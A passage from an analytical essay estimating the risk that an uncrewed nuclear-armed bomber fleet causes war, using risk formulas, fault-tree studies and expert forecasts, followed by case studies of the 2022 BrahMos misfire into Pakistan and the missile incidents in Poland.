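These programs checked information and left the response to people. A government could likewise use automation aboard a crewed bomber to block a release when the aircraft is off course or an order fails authentication. If such a program wrongly reported a problem, the bomb would not be released, whereas a similar error in a program with authority to attack could cause a nuclear strike. The blocking program would still weaken the "always" half of the dilemma, since a false reading could prevent an ordered retaliation. A government that doubts its ability to retaliate may therefore want the crew to be able to override the program, which would restore some of the risk of unauthorised use.

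## Estimating the probability

No state has flown nuclear patrols without a crew, so nobody can count how often they go wrong. An analyst can instead break the path from take-off to war into steps, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply the estimates. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* recommends this approach for catastrophes that have not yet occurred, partly because it can reveal routes to nuclear use that people would otherwise miss. Engineers use it for nuclear power plants and spacecraft, but Hellman sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence.

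For a fleet of uninhabited bombers, the simplest model is:

wars per year = N × H × f × r × w

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of craft on patrol at any moment |
| H | Hours in a year, 8,760 |
| f | Serious failures per hour on patrol |
| r | Chance that a failure leads to a weapon's release or a nuclear detonation |
| w | Chance that the release or detonation leads to war |

The result is a rate, the average number of wars per year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish rates from probabilities. At a rate of x wars a year, the probability of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). For example, a rate of 0.1 a year means an average of ten wars a century and a 63% chance of at least one in any decade.

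The worked example below takes its accident rates and its warhead safety target from American sources. Every other input is an assumption chosen for illustration.

### A crash with the bomb aboard

Suppose a government keeps ten of the imagined patrol bombers in the air at all times. Together they fly 87,600 hours a year, or about 1,217 patrols of 72 hours. Assume two serious accidents per 100,000 hours, which lies between the US Air Force's 2023 rates for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. If every serious accident destroys the aircraft, which is slightly pessimistic, the government loses about 1.75 bombers a year, each with a nuclear bomb aboard.

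The assumed rate is in line with other work on drones. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) cites studies that assumed between one and ten accidents per 100,000 hours. Most of those figures came from expert opinion, because manufacturers don't publish their own.

If the bombs meet the American target of one nuclear detonation per million accidents, the fleet would cause an accidental nuclear explosion about once in 570,000 years. If one such explosion in ten leads to war, the fleet would cause a war this way about once in 5.7 million years.

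A crippled bomber could also cause a war without exploding. If one lost bomber in fifty comes down on the rival's territory, and one such crash in 10,000 leads to war, there would be one war in about 285,000 years, 20 times as frequent as war after an accidental explosion. The fleet's owner would probably give up long before then, since it would lose more than 50 bombers and their bombs in 30 years.

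### An erroneous software order

The one-in-a-million target does not apply when a warhead receives the correct signals. If the bomber stores its own codes and its software wrongly orders an attack, the warhead will very probably work, so r is close to one.

If the software issues such an order once in ten million flight hours, ten bombers would carry out a mistaken nuclear attack about once in 114 years. That error rate is ten times lower than testers could confirm by running 1,000 simulators for four months. War is more likely after such an attack than after a crash, because the bomb would fall on a target that planners had chosen. Assuming a 50% chance of war after each attack, the fleet would cause a war about once in 228 years, which is a 0.44% chance per year, or about 12% over 30 years. This rate is 25,000 times that of war from an accidental explosion.

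A fail-deadly default would be far more dangerous than a rare bug. Suppose the bomber continues its mission whenever it loses contact for longer than a set delay, and that such a loss occurs on one patrol in 1,000. With 1,217 patrols a year, the fleet would carry out more than one nuclear attack every year. Designers could also require a sensor to report a nuclear flash before the bomber attacks. If the sensor gave a false report in one of every 10,000 long losses of contact, a mistaken attack would occur about once every 8,200 years.

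### The assumptions that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example of the erroneous order. All the ranges are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Range tried | Resulting chance of war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers in the air | 10 | 1 to 20 | 0.04% to 0.9% |
| Erroneous attack orders | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 0.004% to 4.3% |
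| Chance that the warhead accepts the order | 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 | 0.0004% to 0.44% |
| Chance that the attack leads to war | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.09% to 0.8% |

The rate of erroneous orders and the chance that the warhead accepts one each change the result by a factor of about 1,000. Nothing else in the table changes it by more than a factor of 20. In the crash example, replacing the Air Force's crewed accident rate with its uncrewed rate would multiply the result by only 2.5.

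Engineers have no practical way to measure a rate of erroneous orders as low as one per billion hours. How the warhead responds to such an order is largely a design choice. If the warhead needs a code that only a person on the ground can send, a software error aboard the aircraft is not enough to cause an attack, though a person could still send the code by mistake.

There is some reason to expect governments to choose the safer design. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI rapidly but keeping it out of nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to delegate such decisions to other people or machines. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. But even a simple if-then rule can produce an erroneous order without AI. A leader who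 refuses to share authority while alive may also want retaliation after his death, as the Soviet leaders who considered Perimeter did.

### Three safeguards and one shared bug

Suppose three safeguards stand between a faulty program and the bomb, and each fails once in a thousand tries. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion tries (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001).

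But suppose all three use the same routine for reading the time, and a bug in that routine causes one in ten of each safeguard's failures. The bug makes all three fail at once, which happens once in 10,000 tries (0.1 × 0.001), or 100,000 times as often as in the first calculation. The table shows how quickly a shared cause removes the benefit of three safeguards.

| Share of each safeguard's failures that comes from the shared bug | All three fail together | Compared with full independence |
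|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | – |
| 0.1% | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times as often |
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million times |

If an event on every patrol tested the safeguards, all three would fail together in the imagined fleet about once in 820,000 years, assuming their failures were fully independent. If 10% of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, all three would fail together about once in eight years. A fourth safeguard that used the same routine would hardly help, because the bug would defeat it too.

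Physical events, as well as bugs, can cause several failures at once. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up operated most of the bomb's safety devices at once, and at Boscombe Down the same cloud caused false readings in both of the Watchkeeper's altimeters. The calculation for the bomber with a flash sensor overlooks such shared causes by treating a lost link and a false flash as unrelated, although a single lightning strike might cause both.

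Several risk factors can also rise at the same time. Suppose that a crisis fills 4% of the year, about two weeks, and that a mistaken attack leads to war 5% of the time in calm periods and 90% of the time in a crisis. During a crisis, the software also issues erroneous orders at ten times its calm-period rate, because leaders have switched on rules that normally stay off. An analyst who multiplied the yearly averages of these factors would underestimate the number of wars by a factor of about 3.6.

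Baum and colleagues use baseball to explain why a long-run average can mislead. By early 2018 the Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8% of the time, but bookmakers gave them a 17% chance that year because the team was good. Similarly, the average risk of a patrol over many years is a poor estimate of the risk of one that a government launches during a crisis.

### What a record without nuclear explosions proves

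The Pentagon lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such records. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. The figure of three billion test hours for software comes from the same calculation, with hours as the trials instead of accidents.

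For 32 accidents, the limit is about 9%. Only 16 of the accidents could have involved a complete weapon, which raises the limit to about 19%. The record is therefore good evidence against a chance of one in four per accident, but it cannot distinguish one in ten from one in a million. Confirming the American target would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The imagined fleet loses 1.75 bombers a year, so it would take 1.7 million years to have that many accidents.

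Even the 19% limit assumes that the accidents were similar and independent, which they were not. Some tested the weapon's firing system far less severely than the break-up at Goldsboro, and hardly at all. Many involved designs that lacked modern safety features, so the record may exaggerate the danger of a new warhead. The list also leaves out many accidents. If 300 accidents had involved complete weapons and none had caused a nuclear explosion, the limit would fall to 1%.

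An appendix to *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) includes two Soviet submarines that sank, one in 1986 with 34 nuclear weapons aboard and one in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. Counting each weapon as a trial would more than double the American sample, but the 34 weapons on one submarine went through the same accident, so they are closer to one trial than to 34.

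None of these accidents tested software with the authority to order an attack. There have been no trials for that kind of failure, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on its probability.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

Published estimates mostly concern a different danger, in which leaders launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. RAND, an American research institute, wrote in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed public attempt to assess it. The paper defines inadvertent war as a nuclear attack that a state launches in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating, which is a narrower term than inadvertent escalation.

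Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance of each further step when several events must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough. For an American or Russian launch, a false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the national leader, and the leader must decide to fire before establishing that the alarm is false.

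Barrett and colleagues took their false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 first-level conference calls about possible threats. They held two second-level calls in each of three years and none in the other four. The researchers treated alarms as random and unconnected, and assumed that Russian systems behave like American ones.

In the model, an alarm during a calm period counts only if both satellites and radar report an attack. In a crisis, a report from either is enough, and an alarm that officers cannot explain in time may also count. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the most likely rate of crises was about one every 50 years, based on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. They also included nuclear terrorism that a state might mistake for an attack by another state, but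 this added little to the probability.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so each has a range instead of a single value. A computer drew values from the ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

| Annual chance of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | If leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
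|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the first case and 5,000 times in the second. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value. Under their assumptions, crises take up less than 0.2% of the time but account for about half the risk in the first case. A government that sent uninhabited bombers on patrol mainly in crises would therefore be flying them when a mistake was most dangerous.

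Keeping weapons farther away also lowers the risk in the model. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk in the first case would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. An uninhabited bomber on a circuit 1,000 kilometres away would need over an hour to reach the coast. But if it were stealthy and radar detected it only 100 kilometres out, the rival would have less than seven minutes of warning.

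### Weaknesses of the model

The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had made a leader explicitly consider immediate retaliation, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Russia did not launch. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update using the observed cases. After n cases with no launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). The single known case therefore gives a chance of one in three, which reflects the lack of data more than any knowledge about leaders.

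When Barrett and colleagues used the same method with fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. With fewer past alarms, there was less evidence that officers would dismiss the next one, so the model gave a higher chance that they would take it seriously.

Barrett and colleagues also treat most inputs as uncorrelated, even though several can worsen at the same time. Their false-alarm data are now more than 40 years old, and NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. They think some inputs are probably too high, but they expect the model to miss some ways the system could fail, so it is unclear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

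They checked the result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no inadvertent war occurred. A calculation equivalent to the rule of three limits the annual chance to about 8%, and their averages are well below that. The test is weak, because an estimate of 5% a year would also have passed. Hellman separately estimated that US–Russian deterrence fails at a rate of about 1% a year. His figure is similar to theirs but covers every cause of nuclear war, so the two estimates do not confirm each other.

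Five years later, two of the same researchers declined to estimate the probability. Baum and colleagues describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and list 60 historical incidents, but write that calculating the probabilities would still require considerable guesswork. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Williams and colleagues collected published lists of close calls, in which the rate varies from about one every two years to one every 24 years.

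### What experts and forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The table gives median answers. Each figure in the last column compares the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 with the respondent's original forecast. A catastrophe means that nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
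|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% | None |
| Inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% | Three times as high |
| Deliberate detonation by 2030, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 4 times (experts), 6.7 times (superforecasters) |
| Catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% | – |

These forecasts are lower than the fault tree's results. A 0.9% annual chance adds up to about 4% over five years for the United States and Russia alone. That is more than three times the experts' figure for inadvertent detonation anywhere, and more than forty times the superforecasters' figure.

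The experts' 1% estimate for an accidental detonation by 2030 is surprisingly high compared with the American safety target. That target is a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident, so it would take about 10,000 accidents to produce a 1% chance. The experts may doubt that every nuclear state meets the target, or they may have been thinking of unauthorised use, since the survey's definition covers any explosion that leaders did not order. They may also find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 10%.

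The median respondent did not expect an accidental detonation to change the risk of catastrophe. But about half the experts and 60% of the superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, while roughly 15% of participants thought it would lower the risk by alarming governments into taking precautions.

The median participant spent nine hours on the survey's two questionnaires, yet 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that was logically inconsistent or contradicted their own explanation. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* observes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of whether forecasting can help governments understand and manage escalation.

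No published estimate appears to isolate what automation adds to the risk. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz measured only how dangerous people thought an automated threat was. Williams and colleagues came closer by asking about a policy of AI risk assessment. The median expert thought it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. If the policy worked only by making AI safer, the median expert must have attributed at least 20% of the total risk to AI. But the question covered AI in general, and an uninhabited bomber could attack by mistake without using AI.

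The fault tree can be used to estimate roughly what automatic launch would change. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a human leader always makes the final decision. American officers raised six alarms to the second level from 1977 to 1983, two in each of three years, so a machine that attacked at that level would have ordered six mistaken attacks.

### Can organisations run dangerous systems reliably?

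Every number in the worked example depends on the people who maintain, program and supervise the craft. Horowitz and colleagues note that an organisation's ability to judge risks and run reliable systems depends at least as much on its bureaucracy as on its technology.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley studied organisations that had few serious accidents despite dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers in this tradition attribute this record to leaders who put safety first, backup staff and equipment, constant practice, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. On this view, a well-run air force could keep an uninhabited fleet safe and improve it with experience.

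Scott Sagan tested that view against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more near-accidents than it predicted. Military leaders want weapons to be safe but also ready to fire. People who fear punishment hide mistakes, and secrecy keeps others from learning about them. Backup systems can also create dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968, for example, had been flying there to monitor an early-warning radar. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, American commanders might have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet first strike.

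Sagan also debated the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. According to Baum and colleagues, Waltz thought deterrence made the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Sagan replied that accidents and false alarms could still cause a war. Deterrence has no effect on a faulty program, because it works by making leaders fear retaliation.

Much of the history of American nuclear safety supports Sagan. Officials gave an assurance that the error behind the false alarm of November 1979 could not recur, but it did within months. The armed forces were also slow to act on Sandia's warnings about unsafe weapons. But engineers eventually built much safer warheads, and large drones now crash less often than they used to.

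Horowitz and colleagues add that an airline can put safety first in a way that a military preparing for war cannot. But aircraft carriers are military too, and their crews learn partly because they launch and land planes constantly and their mistakes soon become visible.

An uninhabited fleet would fly more than 1,200 patrols a year, so it would get the same kind of practice with engines, weather and brief losses of contact, and the optimists may well be right about those. But it would get almost no practice with real attack orders, so a fault in that part of the software could go unnoticed through decades of safe flying. The fleet's owners could rehearse such orders in realistic exercises, but a realistic exercise can easily look like an attack, as officers at NORAD discovered in 1979.

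## Following one accident through to war

The estimates so far assume that a mistaken nuclear attack leads to war half the time, and a crash on a rival's territory once in 10,000 times. Both figures depend on how people in the other country would respond. They would have to notice the craft or the explosion, then work out whose it was, judge whether it was deliberate and choose a reply, perhaps while believing that their own missiles and leaders would be destroyed within minutes.

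### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it had developed with Russia. It crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) calls this the first time one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another. The times below come mostly from the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), which relies on Pakistani military statements for the flight.

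| Pakistan time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar detects the missile 104 km inside India |
| 18:46:45 | The missile crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes 124 km inside Pakistan |
| That night | Pakistan reportedly stops all flights for nearly six hours and puts strike aircraft on high alert |
| 10 March | Pakistan announces the intrusion and protests to India's senior diplomat |
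| 11 March | India says that it fired the missile by accident |
| 12 March | Pakistan demands a joint investigation |
| 14 March, 13:00 | Pakistani bases reportedly end their alert |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers |

Pakistan's officers had six minutes and 46 seconds between detection and impact. A stealthy bomber detected 100 kilometres from the coast would give about as much warning.

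Pakistan may not have tracked the missile well, though its military called its response perfect. The military placed the first detection near Sirsa, while Indian officials said the missile had come from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists finds Ambala more likely because India has a known BrahMos base nearby. At the reported speed, the missile would have covered that distance in about four minutes, so Pakistan may have missed more than a third of the flight. Pakistan's speed figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Dawn, an air force officer put the speed at Mach 2.5 to 3, but covering 124 kilometres in three minutes and 44 seconds implies about Mach 1.9 at the reported altitude. The missile may have slowed down as it ran out of fuel.

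Radar also could not show what the missile carried. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but a Pakistani official described it to Reuters as nuclear-capable (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The day after the crash, Pakistan's military, which by then had the wreckage, said the missile was "certainly unarmed".

### Two days without an explanation

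India could have called Pakistan within minutes on the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. The directors had promised in February 2021 to use it for any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding, but nobody used it that evening. Instead, according to Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Indian Air Force officials moved to shut down their missile systems so that no more missiles could launch, which Pakistan would have wanted to know.

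Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan's army did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, so the claim depends on sources nobody else can check. The reported alert of Pakistan's strike aircraft makes the claim plausible.

India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, and its officials later blamed human error. Kadidal (2022) reports that the official inquiry found three officers had departed from standard procedures. More detail came out when one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes the Indian Air Force as saying that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box. The air force said the crew knew this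 and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma replied that he had been trained only in maintenance and had followed his instructions.

People were therefore beside this missile, and they didn't prevent the launch. India could also question them that night, yet it took two days to admit the accident and more than five months to announce a finding. The owner of an uninhabited craft would have only data and software to examine, and might need longer to learn what had happened. But India didn't need to know the cause to tell Pakistan that the launch was a mistake.

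### Why the missile did not start a war

The Stimson Center attributes the restraint partly to timing. The 2021 ceasefire was holding, Pakistan was preoccupied with its border with Afghanistan, and India was preoccupied with its border with China. Pakistan's military said publicly that it was not attributing any intention to India, and India expressed regret. Kimball adds that the missile killed no civilians and hit no military target.

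It is less clear why the missile hit nothing important. Indian defence sources said it had followed a wartime trajectory, but that "certain factors" had kept any stored target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the missile was programmed with a wartime route but no final target. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022), however, describes most BrahMos missiles as pre-programmed with military, nuclear or political targets in Pakistan, which they might hit even if launched by accident. If The Caravan is right, luck did more than India's precautions to keep the missile from hitting such a target.

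The missile's speed probably helped too, because it crashed, without exploding, before anyone had to decide whether to retaliate. Christopher Clary of the Stimson Center told Bloomberg that Pakistan would have had a few minutes at most, perhaps only seconds, to coordinate a response. Pakistani officers said they had not tried to shoot it down because their peacetime rules differ from those in a war or a crisis.

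An Indian government lawyer later told a court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) reports. He was defending the officers' dismissals, so he had a reason to make their mistake sound serious.

### Whose missile hit Przewodów?

Pakistan had little doubt about the origin of the missile that entered its territory, but Poland had more difficulty identifying the one that killed two men on 15 November 2022 in Przewodów, a village near the Ukrainian border, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, according to Babel's *Polish law enforcement officers claim that a Ukrainian missile fell in Poland* (2023). A Russian attack on Poland could have drawn all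 of NATO into a war with Russia.

The Polish president, Andrzej Duda, said the missile was Russian-made, from an S-300 air defence system, but nobody yet knew who had fired it. Ukraine also used Soviet-designed S-300s, so the type of missile did not show which side had fired it. By the next day Duda thought it "highly probable" that the missile came from Ukrainian air defences. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, agreed, and said there was no sign of a deliberate attack or of Russian preparations for one.

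Kyiv Independent's *There is evidence that Ukrainian air defense missile fell in Przewodow* describes how a Polish-American team examined the remnants and the crater, then calculated the missile's direction and how much fuel it had burned. Ukraine's military reportedly told its allies that it had tried to intercept a Russian missile nearby. According to Kyiv Independent's *Polish investigation concludes Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish territory* (2023), Polish experts later found that even a battery in Belarus would have been out of range, at least 150 kilometres away. They also found that the missile should have destroyed itself in the air but did not.

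President Volodymyr Zelensky denied that the missile was Ukrainian, and in September 2023 a Ukrainian official still refused to treat the Polish conclusion as final. But Poland and its allies could decide without Ukraine's agreement not to retaliate against Russia. They had wreckage to examine, Russian forces were not preparing to fight them, and they could safely wait a day.

Another government might have neither the evidence nor the time. An uninhabited bomber that fell into deep water would leave little to examine. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that a third party could be responsible for an apparent attack.

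### An armed craft crosses the border

Suppose the imagined bomber loses its link, turns the wrong way and crosses the rival's coast. It might then fly on for hours, and nobody below would know what it was going to do.

The rival's officers would want to know where the bomber was heading, when its program would turn it around and whether anyone had sent the code to arm its bomb. Pilots could answer by radio, or show that they were lost by following a fighter to an airfield. With nobody aboard, only the operators at the owner's ground station could answer, and they would not know the bomber's position if the downlink had failed.

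The operators could still give the rival the bomber's stored plan for a lost link. The rival could then check their account against its own radar. If the operators predict that the bomber will turn north in five minutes, and it does, their claim of an accident becomes more believable. But a fault in the navigation or flight software could make the prediction wrong, and the rival might take an honest mistake for a lie. The plan would also reveal how a secret aircraft behaves, so the operators would probably need permission from someone senior, and they might have less than seven minutes to get it.

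The owner could go further and invite the rival to shoot the bomber down. That would strongly signal good faith, but it would not be safe. Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that when Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, a missile from an F-35 sent to intercept them hit a house. Shooting down the bomber could also scatter plutonium over the rival's territory, even if the warhead's safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion.

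If the owner stays silent, the rival has only its own sensors to rely on. It might notice that no other bombers are coming and no missile bases are preparing to launch, much as Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack. This is less reassuring when the intruder is a bomber, because a single nuclear bomb on the capital could kill the people who would order retaliation. A cautious government might therefore disperse its leaders and ready its missiles while it waited. The owner would see those preparations and might wonder whether the rival was about to attack.

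### A craft goes missing

In mid-December 2022 Polish forces tracked a missile across their country and lost it near Bydgoszcz, more than 200 kilometres from Warsaw. Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still investigating fall of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025) reports that Poland did not announce it had found the wreck until late April 2023. The missile was a Russian Kh-55, a type the Soviet Union designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Poland's military said this one had posed no threat.

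Governments would have more time to respond to a lost nuclear weapon than to an armed intruder, but also more chances to make things worse. The owner would have to choose between asking for the weapon back, which would prompt the rival to start searching, and saying nothing, which would leave people near a damaged warhead without a warning. A secret recovery mission, such as the United States considered for its drone in Iran, would put the owner's soldiers in the rival's territory. If the rival discovered them, it might mistake them for the start of an invasion.

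The most useful information would be where the craft crashed, what hazards the warhead posed and whether it had received an arming signal. The survivors of the Goldsboro crash could tell investigators that their bombs' switches had been on safe when they jumped. With an uninhabited craft, the owner would instead have the last data it transmitted. The owner's weapon designers could explain how to approach the wreck without setting off the explosive, but they might be reluctant to say much because those details would also help the rival study the bomb.

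Foreign experts can sometimes help identify a weapon. A cruise missile crashed in eastern Poland on 30 July 2026. With help from a Ukrainian expert, prosecutors identified it as Russian within about a day and concluded that it had been made that spring, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Russian missile that hit Poland was made only months earlier* (2026).

But the wreck could also contain evidence that looks damning. If technicians recovered the bomber's mission file, they might find a target in their own country, even though the file would hold that target on every routine patrol, just as the BrahMos apparently held a wartime route during an inspection. The owner could avoid this by leaving the target out and sending it only with an attack order, but the bomber would then need a working communications link to receive its target.

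### A warhead explodes

No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident, so there is no case to learn from. Satellites would probably detect the flash at once. Finding out whose bomb it was could take much longer, because laboratories would need samples of the radioactive debris and would take days to analyse them.

The lack of a crew would matter less in this case, since the explosion would have killed anyone aboard. But a crew might have reported a fire or a loss of control beforehand, and a recording of that call would be evidence of an accident. An uncrewed aircraft could transmit fault data automatically, but the rival would have to trust that the owner had not edited the data, unless the rival had picked up the same transmission at its own listening stations and could read it.

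The response would depend heavily on where the weapon exploded and how large the explosion was. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the United States would be less likely to see an attack by Poseidon as limited if it hit a city or a major military base, or if its wider effects were severe enough. A small explosion over an empty ocean would at least leave leaders with a choice. If an explosion destroyed a city, they would face enormous pressure to respond before they knew the cause, especially if they expected more weapons to follow.

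More weapons might follow, because the imagined fleet keeps ten bombers in the air with the same software, and a fault that released one bomb could release others. The most useful information the owner could give the rival would therefore be where the other nine bombers are and which have answered a recall. The owner would have to send this within minutes to a government that had just suffered a nuclear explosion. Officers would also have to warn the rival before turning the nine bombers round, since an unexplained movement of the whole fleet could look like the next stage of an attack.

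Other governments could use their own satellites and radars to confirm parts of the account. An ally of the rival would be the most persuasive witness, as the United States was for Poland after a missile landed in Przewodów.

### Why "it was a malfunction" may not be believed

A government that had attacked on purpose might also claim a malfunction. It could fire one weapon to test a rival's defences, or to frighten the rival during a war, and then blame the software to discourage retaliation. An uninhabited craft would suit this well because it would have no pilot for the rival to capture and question.

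Some Pakistani officials still think that India did something similar in 2022. Moeed Yusuf, then Pakistan's national security adviser, called for an investigation into whether the launch was "something more intentional", according to Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once headed the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said that "the launch was no accident", as The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* reports. He argued that nobody could launch such a missile without high-level political approval and long planning.

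The Center for International Strategic Studies' *Crisis by Confusion*, by an adviser to the same organisation, bases a similar argument on the missile's layers of safeguards and authorisation. India had encouraged this reasoning. Its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, called the launch regrettable but told parliament in the same speech that the missile system was very reliable and its safety procedures were of the highest order, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022). A failure of safeguards becomes harder to believe the more a government has praised them. This would be especially awkward for a country with a nuclear bomber, because it would have spent years assuring the world that the aircraft could not attack by mistake.

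India made matters worse by changing its explanation from technical malfunction to human error. Inquiries often revise a first guess, so the change is not suspicious in itself. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that India had agreed a $375 million BrahMos sale to the Philippines six weeks before the accident, which gave it a financial reason to blame people instead of the missile. The Wire noted that the launch came about 21 minutes after sunset, when crews rarely do routine maintenance.

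Pakistan asked what type of missile it was, what path it flew, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance. India refused a joint investigation. Answering the questions could have made its claim of an accident more credible, but would also have shown a rival much about its readiness for war. So even an honest government can have good reasons to withhold evidence that would clear it.

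An accident is still much the more likely explanation. India gained nothing obvious from the launch, and its lawyer admitted in open court that the country "stood embarrassed before the international community". If India had staged the accident, it would also be strange for one of the officers who took the blame to file a public lawsuit. Yet Kazmi, writing for the same Pakistani think tank, took details from that lawsuit as further proof that the launch was deliberate.

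If the software is complex, even the platform's owner may not know whether its action was deliberate. Kahn warns that it could be difficult to determine whether an action was planned, particularly if the state using an automated system understands it poorly. Such a government might announce a malfunction, find no fault in the code and have to change its story.

Quick concessions by the weapon's owner would be more convincing than any explanation. If India had called before Pakistan announced the intrusion, and had offered to let Pakistani officers see the disabled launchers, sceptics would have had a weaker case. But an explanation may not need to be fully believed to prevent war. Kidwai's doubts did not lead to war, because the missile had harmed nobody and no second one followed. A leader who wants to avoid war can also publicly accept a doubtful explanation, since it offers a reason not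 to retaliate.

### Does past restraint predict future restraint?

So far, accidents have raised tensions without starting a war, and Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear states have spent heavily to prevent accidents from escalating. They also cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued in 1995 that states almost never start a war merely to strike first. On this view, leaders know how destructive a nuclear war would be and look hard for a reason to wait. The incidents in Pakistan in 2022 and Poland later that year are consistent with that.

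But the BrahMos accident happened during a calm period, as did the bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule, in or near countries friendly to the United States. Przewodów was closer to a crisis, but NATO and Russia were not fighting each other directly. The full title of CISAC's *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* includes the qualifier "this time". The Federation of American Scientists thinks that the same accident and Indian silence could have been very dangerous in February 2019, when India and Pakistan were bombing each other's territory. During that crisis, Pakistan activated the body that controls its nuclear weapons as a signal to India.

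A crisis removes several of the things that helped in 2022. Officers may have orders to shoot, and governments may have moved warheads onto their missiles. Leaders who expect an attack also need less evidence to believe one is happening. The short distance between the two countries matters more too. According to Scientific American, a missile from India would reach Pakistan's capital in five to ten minutes.

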